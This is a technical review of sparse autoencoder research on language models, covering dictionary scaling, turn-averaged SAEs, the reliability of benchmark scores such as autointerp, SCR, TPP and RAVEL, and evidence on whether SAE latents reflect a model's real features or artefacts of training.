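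Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off as i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature falls off as n^(−β) when n latents represent it. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller, almost all new latents eventually go to common curved features. In one simulation with a single curved feature among simple ones, a dictionary of 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

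Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shapes of the model's features. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from hollow spheres. In six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling as latents were added, with an exponent of about 0.05, and some spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. Language models show evidence of such variation, so this result is the best argument against runaway absorption.

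The public dictionaries also show little sign of thousands of latents lying on one low-dimensional shape. Such latents would have nearly parallel directions, but in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found at most 10 to 100 latents that were nearly parallel to another. In the one dictionary they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each of these latents was dead. Similarly, dictionaries of different sizes divided the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku in much the same way. Michaud and colleagues still leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a model's features.

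### Long transcripts

Even a good dictionary produces too much to read when a transcript is long. With 100 active latents per token, a 1,000-token reply gives 100,000 activations, many of them about individual words or punctuation. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) criticise SAEs for often recovering only highly local concepts. To address this, they train some latents to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens.

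*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the activations over each turn of a conversation and trains an SAE of unchanged design on the averages. If two tokens have activations (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), which keeps what they share but loses the difference between them. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, training a dictionary of 32,768 latents on 1.58 million turns took about an hour and a half on four H100 GPUs.

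These are the errors of three versions with 128 active latents, as a share of the average squared length of what they rebuild:

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on turn averages | 9.7% | 179.9% |
| Trained on single tokens | 35.5% | 16.2% |
| Trained on both | 11.6% | 16.7% |

The 9.7% figure comes from turn averages being easier to reconstruct, and it isn't evidence that the SAE captures more of the model's activity. On single tokens, the SAE's error is 179.9%, worse than the 100% it would get by returning zero.

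The averages retain much of what a reader wants to know about a turn. In one example, the model wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's top latents concerned digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues chose such examples by hand, but they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 2,000 turns. It rated the turn-averaged latents a better description of the turn than the ordinary SAE's most strongly firing latents in 79.7% of comparisons. However, when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the descriptions alone, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95.0% with ordinary ones, which often refer to distinctive words.

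Turn-averaged latents also make attribution graphs smaller. A conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens would give about 5,000 nodes over four layers instead of 128,000. Der and colleagues examined a 14-turn conversation in which the model ended up repeating itself. With turn-averaged latents, they traced the repetition to a latent for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to earlier turns about nuclear weapons. The ordinary SAE's graph led to latents for chemical names and a data format. But when they tested the strongest edges by intervention, the turn-averaged graphs predicted effect sizes less well than the ordinary ones.

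### Frontier models of 2026

Little has been published about SAEs on the strongest models of 2026. According to Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, its researchers used SAE latents in their work for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which reports the model's safety tests. They compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents, but still found it unwieldy to study transcripts this way. The note doesn't report the dictionary's size, the variance it explains or its effect on the model's loss.

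Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such figures for any frontier model released in 2026. The open suites are not a substitute, since their largest models have 27 and 35 billion parameters, and the widest dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 is about a thirtieth the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. If larger models need more latents for the same error, as Gao and colleagues found within the GPT-4 family, a good score on one of these open models is weak evidence of how well a similar dictionary would do on a much larger one.

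## Which scores of sparse autoencoder quality can be trusted?

An SAE may reconstruct activations well even when its latents have no clear meaning. Researchers therefore also score SAEs on how well a short description fits each latent and how cleanly the latents separate concepts, such as a person's gender and profession. New SAE designs often beat older ones only narrowly on these scores, so it matters whether these small improvements are real.

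### Autointerp and what it misses

In the autointerp procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model describes a latent and then predicts how strongly it fires on other passages. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced yes-or-no tests that need less compute. In detection, a judge model uses the description to say whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the judge says whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones the latent fires on. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a latent fires on "the" only in legal documents, but the description mentions only "the". The judge will do well at fuzzing but poorly at detection, because it will expect the latent to fire on almost any passage.

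The description also depends on which examples the first model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on a latent's strongest activations are often concise but miss the weaker ones, while those based on an even sample of all strengths can be too broad to be useful.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests that has become the standard way to compare SAEs, includes a version of detection. For each of 1,000 latents, the judge gets 14 passages, four on which the latent fires and ten chosen at random. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so the useful range of scores is fairly narrow.

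A latent can pass this test and still be unreliable. Suppose it fires on only half of all requests for harmful advice. The description "requests for harmful advice" fits the four passages on which the latent fires, and the ten random passages probably contain no such requests, so the judge classifies every passage correctly. To expose the fault, the test would need to include requests for harmful advice on which the latent doesn't fire, and it hardly ever does.

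Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often latents fail to fire on text similar to the passages that activate them. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 short passages on which the latent fires and asked for ten new ones of the same kind, without writing a description first. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had autointerp scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

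To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, human annotators rated a sample without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Eight well-described latents never fired on the new passages, but the test may have been unfair to three of them, because their passages began with the key words and so gave no context before them.

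Most latents did well on this test, but average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Autointerp scores for Gemma Scope SAEs, however, rise with width. Both trends would make sense if wider dictionaries contain more specific latents, which are easier to describe but fail to activate on some inputs that fit the description. Feature absorption is one known cause of such failures, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, also lost sensitivity as they grew.

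These averages cover only latents that fire fairly often and need little context. This filter excluded 51% of the latents in the narrowest SAEs and 79% in the widest. Tian and colleagues found the same decline with looser and stricter filters, and after adjusting for how often latents fire.

### Scores based on labelled concepts

Besides autointerp, SAEBench measures loss recovered, feature absorption, and how well an SAE can make a model "unlearn" hazardous biology. The other four scores start from concepts people have already labelled.

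Sparse probing asks whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, such as whether a text is in French. It averages each latent's activation over the text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between French and other texts. It then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and the score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. SAEBench uses 35 such tasks from five datasets. A later addition called sae-probes uses 113 datasets and tunes each classifier more carefully. (It comes from a study that compared SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones.)

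RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact without changing others. For example, a trained mask selects which latents will have their values copied from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The "cause" score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the "isolation" score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The "disentangle" score is the average of the two.

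Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professors and nurses. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judgement about which latents to ablate with a calculation. They train a second classifier to predict gender, with weights p, and rank each latent i by the size of

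(D_i · p) × (its average activation for one gender − its average for the other)

They set the top N latents to zero and test the original classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If ablation raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on unbiased data reaches 90%, SCR is 15/30 = 0.5.

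Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. It trains one classifier for each of several professions and ablates the N latents that contribute most to one classifier. The score is the fall in that classifier's accuracy minus the average fall in the others. If the classifier for dentists loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2 each, TPP is 0.18.

Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the loss-recovered and autointerp scores generally improved, while absorption got worse and SCR fell for most designs. No L0 was best for every score. The researchers decided against combining the scores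 into one number because any weighting would have been arbitrary.

### How much the scores vary by chance

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these scores: autointerp, both forms of sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. (Chanin was also one of the developers of SAEBench.) The simplest check was to run each test five times on the same SAE, a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the runs is then noise in the test. These are some of the results, where "top-50" means that the test ablated 50 latents:

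| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
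| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |

The last column applies when someone runs the test once on each of two SAEs. If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2 × s. With only five runs to estimate s, a 95% test requires a difference of 2.78 times that amount, where 1.96 would do if s were known exactly:

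smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Suppose two SAEs score 0.09 and 0.14 on TPP top-50. The standard deviation is 0.021, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.021 ≈ 0.083, and the difference of 0.05 is too small to show that the second SAE is better. Two equally good SAEs would differ by at least that much about one time in six. Running the test three times on each SAE and comparing the averages would lower the threshold to about 2.3 s, or 0.048, and the difference would just pass. (The audit puts the threshold for three runs at 1.6 s, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

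TPP top-50 looks so bad partly because its mean is close to zero; its standard deviation is about the same as that of SCR top-500. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each vary by nearly 0.02, but their average varies by only 0.001. Presumably a mask that changes the intended fact more often also disturbs the other facts more often, so the changes in the two scores cancel when averaged.

The pattern was similar for SAEs on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, although the standard deviations differed by up to a factor of two. Setting an exact threshold for an SAE therefore requires measuring the noise on that SAE.

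### Telling SAEs apart

Even a score with little noise can't reliably rank SAEs that differ by less than that noise. Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens. They were a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 50 and with 100 active latents per token. For each score, the audit divided the spread between the four SAEs by the score's variation from one training checkpoint to the next. This ratio was about 14 for squared reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL disentangle and 1.8 for autointerp. For SCR with 50 or more latents it was 1.5, so choosing the better SAE from a single checkpoint would be close to guessing.

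A harder test used four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes they trained on at each step. Chanin trained each version three times for 300 million tokens and measured how much of the variation in each score was due to the version, the training run and the checkpoint. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores, counting each setting as a separate score. Pure noise would exceed that share less than once in a thousand simulations. Four of the seven scores concern reconstruction or dead latents, and the others are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents and RAVEL disentangle. The version accounted for 9% of the variation in SCR top-10, a commonly used setting.

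For nine of the 34 scores, a different version came out best in each of the three training runs. Random choices would produce about 13 such cases, so the count adds no evidence against the scores. Some of this inconsistency may even be correct, if the four versions are about equally good. The more consistent scores also differed on which version was best. The version with one nested size had the best squared error in all three runs, while the version with two did best on sae-probes with five latents.

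### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should normally improve as it trains. In the 1.5-billion-token runs, scores on autointerp, RAVEL disentangle and both forms of sparse probing rose, but SCR and TPP top-500 fell for all four SAEs. TPP top-500 fell by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens. For the two BatchTopK SAEs, SCR fell even when the test ablated only ten latents.

When Karvonen and colleagues introduced SCR and TPP in 2024, they also checked how the scores changed during training and found that both rose on average. With up to 50 latents ablated, SCR reached 85% of its final value within the first 20 million tokens. Their training runs ended at about 200 million tokens, while Chanin's slopes leave out the first 100 million. Both findings could be right if the scores rise quickly at first and then slowly decline. In that case, the decline implies only that a partly trained SAE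 may score higher than a fully trained one, not, as Chanin writes, that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

The SAEs may also be at fault. The training objective doesn't reward separating gender from profession, so an SAE could get worse at it while its reconstructions improve. SAEBench found that wider SAEs often did worse on SCR, and suggested that the dictionaries might be splitting concepts into too many latents. To tell whether the metric or the SAE is at fault, researchers need to know which features the SAE should have found.

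### A synthetic model with known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features in superposition in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time, and each feature's direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the most similar other direction.

A few features are common and most are rare, which makes the data more realistic. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together, just as no animal is both a dog and a bird. Features also have weak random correlations with each other. The SAEs have fewer latents (4,096) than the data has features, because the same is probably true of dictionaries for real models.

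With the truth known, the quality of an SAE can be measured directly:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine similarity of their directions.
- F1 measures whether a latent fires at the right times. It combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects.

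Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite their poor reconstruction, with an F1 of up to about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974, so the data contained most of the information needed to identify the features. The SAEs were at a little disadvantage in this comparison because they were trained without labels and had to cover 16,384 features with 4,096 latents. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. These results match SAEBench's results on real models, which is some evidence that the artificial data resemble real activations in the relevant ways.

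Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. They seem to use accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activation. Reconstruction error, though very precise, can therefore rank an SAE higher even when it matches the true features less well.

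### Agreement with the truth

Chanin recreated sparse probing, SCR and TPP with the synthetic features in place of languages and professions, and applied them to 35 trained SAEs of five designs. The audit then compared each score's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement:

| Latents ablated | SCR | TPP | TPP on features too rare for the SAE to learn |
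|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 | +0.75 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 | +0.71 |

SCR tracks SAE quality fairly well when it ablates ten latents, but with 500 it gives worse SAEs higher scores. Even with ten, it scored a perfect SAE, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features, below 11 of the trained ones. These results support Chanin's view that the score falls during training because the metric is flawed. The evidence is weaker for the 500-latent setting, though, because 500 latents are about an eighth of a synthetic SAE's dictionary but less than 1% of a 65,000-latent dictionary.

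TPP has a different problem. It is uncorrelated with MCC when it uses ten latents, and with 500 it correlates positively with MCC but negatively with F1 (−0.49). At every setting, it correlates more strongly with MCC when it is tested on features that the SAE isn't expected to have learned.

Sparse probing did best. Its scores on features the SAE should have learned correlated with MCC at +0.48 to +0.87, depending on the task and number of latents. However, it can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

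The synthetic test can't assess autointerp or RAVEL, because its artificial features have no meaning in words and there is no language model to edit. The correlations also depend on the test's settings, and nobody knows which settings are closest to a real model. When Chanin changed how often features fire or how much their strength varies, the correlation between SCR top-10 and MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though with only five SAEs per variation.

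SynthSAEBench also assumes that every feature is a single direction, so it doesn't test how well a design handles curved features such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe it as a lower bound. A design that fails even when the benchmark's assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model, though success on the benchmark doesn't guarantee success there.

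### Which scores to report

Chanin recommends reporting the reconstruction measures, both forms of sparse probing, RAVEL disentangle and autointerp, but avoiding SCR, TPP and RAVEL's separate cause and isolation scores. Of the scores based on concepts, sae-probes was the most reliable, probably because it uses so many datasets and tunes its classifiers. Chanin suggests improving the other tests in the same way. The audit's studies of training and of similar SAEs used only Gemma 2 2B, so the scores may rank differently on other models.

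Even the recommended scores have a serious blind spot. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent still fired on the same text but wrote another latent's direction. A second control replaced the SAE with a random one of the same L0:

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
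| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random SAE's autointerp score is about what a judge would get by always answering "no", and its probing scores show that 0.74 doesn't indicate a good SAE. Other random baselines, including SAEs with some parts frozen at their starting values, are harder to beat. Autointerp and both forms of sparse probing depend only on when latents fire, so they couldn't detect that every latent now had the wrong decoder direction. Steering, ablation and attribution graphs all use those directions, so anyone choosing an SAE for such work needs at least one score that tests the decoder. Of the scores Chanin recommends, only RAVEL disentangle and the reconstruction measures do this.

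## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own features or artefacts of training?

A latent can have a clear meaning and score well even if the language model has no matching feature. Training optimises an SAE to reconstruct activations with few active latents, and the SAE can sometimes do this better by recombining the model's features than by finding them.

### Splitting and merging

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary divides one latent into several narrower ones, as happened to the San Francisco latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Splitting is not necessarily a fault, because if larger dictionaries only added detail, researchers could choose the level of detail they wanted.

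Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger SAEs capture information that smaller ones miss. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A new latent reduced the reconstruction error if it carried information that the small SAE had missed. If the small SAE already had a similar latent, the error usually rose, because the same information now counted twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest, so small SAEs are incomplete.

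Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, which is the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. If there are three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, with one latent for each combination, needs only one.

The L1 penalty also favours the merger. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Once the dictionary has room for all nine combinations, training therefore favours them, even if the model represents colour and shape independently.

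Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large one. This "meta-SAE" decomposed the direction of an Albert Einstein latent into a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The model may also have a real Einstein feature whose direction lies close to those of related concepts.

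Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is likely to give canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Absorption and hedging

Absorption comes from the same incentive, in cases where one feature implies another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention the example of a latent for words that start with "L", which may stay silent on "lion" because a separate "lion" latent is active. The saving is easy to work out if both facts have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1:

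| Word | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | "starts with L" | "starts with L" |
| "lion" | "starts with L" and "lion" | "lion", now pointing halfway between the two directions |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words exactly, but absorption uses one fewer active latent for each "lion". Unlike the blue square example, it doesn't need a larger dictionary, since both dictionaries have two latents. No term in the training objective penalises it. But a researcher who ablates the "starts with L" latent may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter of "lion".

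In 2025, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described another distortion, feature hedging, which affects dictionaries that are too narrow for the features in the data. Suppose an SAE has only one latent, and the activations contain two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Feature 2 is active on half of the tokens where feature 1 is active, and almost never elsewhere. If the latent outputs (1, 0) whenever feature 1 is active, the squared error is 0 on half of those tokens and 1 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. If it outputs (1, 0.5) instead, the error falls to 0.25 on each of those tokens, although the latent now matches neither feature.

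A wider dictionary should reduce hedging by making room for a second latent, but it also has more specific latents that can absorb general ones. SAEBench found more absorption as dictionaries grew, so there may be no width that avoids both faults.

### What changes with the random seed

An SAE starts from random weights. If its latents were the model's own features, a different start should produce the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

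"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. In one pair, 42% of the latents had a match in the other SAE. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched latents still looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865, but the latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

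In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

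Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for stable latents firing more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, such as one for "Tro" at the start of words, compared with 11% for stable latents.

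Unstable latents aren't simply noise, because their directions span much the same part of the activation space in different SAEs. This would happen if the SAEs chose different axes for the same plane. To test whether this could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but a latent for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Features with several dimensions, such as the ring of weekdays, could therefore cause some of the instability. However, the shared region in GPT-2 has an effective size of about 60% of the full space, or some 450 to 500 dimensions, so agreement between two SAEs on this region is much weaker evidence about the model than agreement on a plane would be.

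More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Under 1% of latents in ReLU SAEs were unstable, but these SAEs explained less of the variance than TopK SAEs at a similar sparsity.

### Should consistency be a standard?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in a position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), that researchers should report how well SAEs agree across training runs. Otherwise, researchers have to interpret every new SAE from scratch, and nobody can replicate a circuit made of latents that exist in only one run. The proposed measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), here the average similarity between the paired latents of two SAEs. TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations reached an MCC of 0.80.

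The average could be 0.80 even if 40% of the latents had no real counterpart. For example, 60% could match at 0.98 and the rest at 0.53.

The position paper also gives a mathematical reason to hope that SAEs can do better. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most k dictionary directions, and no two such sums give the same activation. Then, with enough suitable data, any two dictionaries that fit must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions. In a small test with 16 known features, three active at a time, TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. Real SAEs never fit exactly, though, and for 16,384 latents with 64 active, the proof would use at least 10^360 activations. Less data might be enough, but the proof gives little assurance about SAEs of realistic size.

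Consistency across training runs is a reasonable requirement for reusing results, but consistent latents aren't necessarily the model's own features. The training objective causes absorption, so every run may produce the same "starts with L" latent that fails to activate on "lion".

### Interpretable latents from a random model

A more direct check is to train SAEs on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the model as it was before training. As a control, they ran the trained model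 on random vectors instead of token embeddings, drawing a new vector each time a token appeared.

In the fuzzing form of autointerp, scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smaller models.

One explanation is that the text itself has sparse structure. Each token appears rarely, and a random network largely preserves the differences between tokens, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found evidence of this by measuring how many different tokens activate each latent. In the trained model, latents fired on increasingly varied tokens in later layers, as expected of more abstract features, while in the random models they still fired on only one or a few tokens.

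The SAEs may have described the random models correctly, since those activations do contain information about individual tokens. A high autointerp score is therefore not evidence that the model learned something. Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models. This is another example of the dead-salmon problem, and reproducibility is a better null test here than autointerp. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomised GPT-2, few latents were stable, although many descriptions still scored well.

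### Known features that SAEs miss

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested whether SAEs recover known features. They built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

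| SAE design | Features recovered, all equally frequent | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features had unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost exclusively the most common features. The frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of the features accounted for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features and still reconstruct the activations fairly well.

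The result is harder to dismiss when all features were equally frequent, because each contributed the same amount. Three SAE designs still explained about 67% of the variance while finding almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These SAEs had learned a different dictionary that reconstructed the activations reasonably well.

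The test may be harder than recovering features from a real model. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference in a reading is about 0.45, whereas it would be about 0.26 with 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency task was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this result to TopK's strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

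### SAEs with frozen random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that could learn only in part:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** Each latent reads the activation along a fixed random direction. Training sets its threshold and its decoder direction.
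- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns freely.

If the usual scores reward real features, the trained SAE should score much higher than its frozen versions. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the trained SAE scored 0.90 on autointerp, and the best frozen version scored 0.87. The corresponding scores were 0.72 and 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 on causal editing with RAVEL.

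These three near-ties come from more than one frozen SAE. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing. Its random directions were also drawn from a distribution fitted to real activations, so they carried some information about those activations before training. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing. No frozen version matched the trained SAE on everything, and the frozen encoder did clearly worse on autointerp, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

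The comparisons also used just three training runs per version. Even so, across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With so few runs, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama 3 8B, nearly all editing scores lay between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 (0 for cause and 1 for isolation), so these near-ties may only mean that none of the SAEs could edit well there.

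### How frozen is the soft-frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 random starting directions, so a soft-frozen latent can't align fully with an arbitrary feature. But it can move a long way towards one, because the minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. The latent could then be 0.8 of its starting direction plus 0.6 of a real feature's direction. This would give it a similarity of about 0.6 to the feature, some 29 times the typical similarity between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions (about 0.02).

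The effect of this freedom is visible when the limit gets tighter. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, all with directions that started out uniformly random:

| Limit on the decoder | Largest possible component in a new direction | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
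| Similarity of at least 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Similarity of at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fully frozen | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing performance drops most when the decoder can't move at all, which suggests that even a modest turn towards useful directions helps a lot. Limiting the decoder's movement hardly changes probing scores because probing, like autointerp, ignores the decoder, and the encoder was free to learn in every row. Good probing and autointerp scores with a frozen decoder therefore don't show that random latents can pass these two tests.

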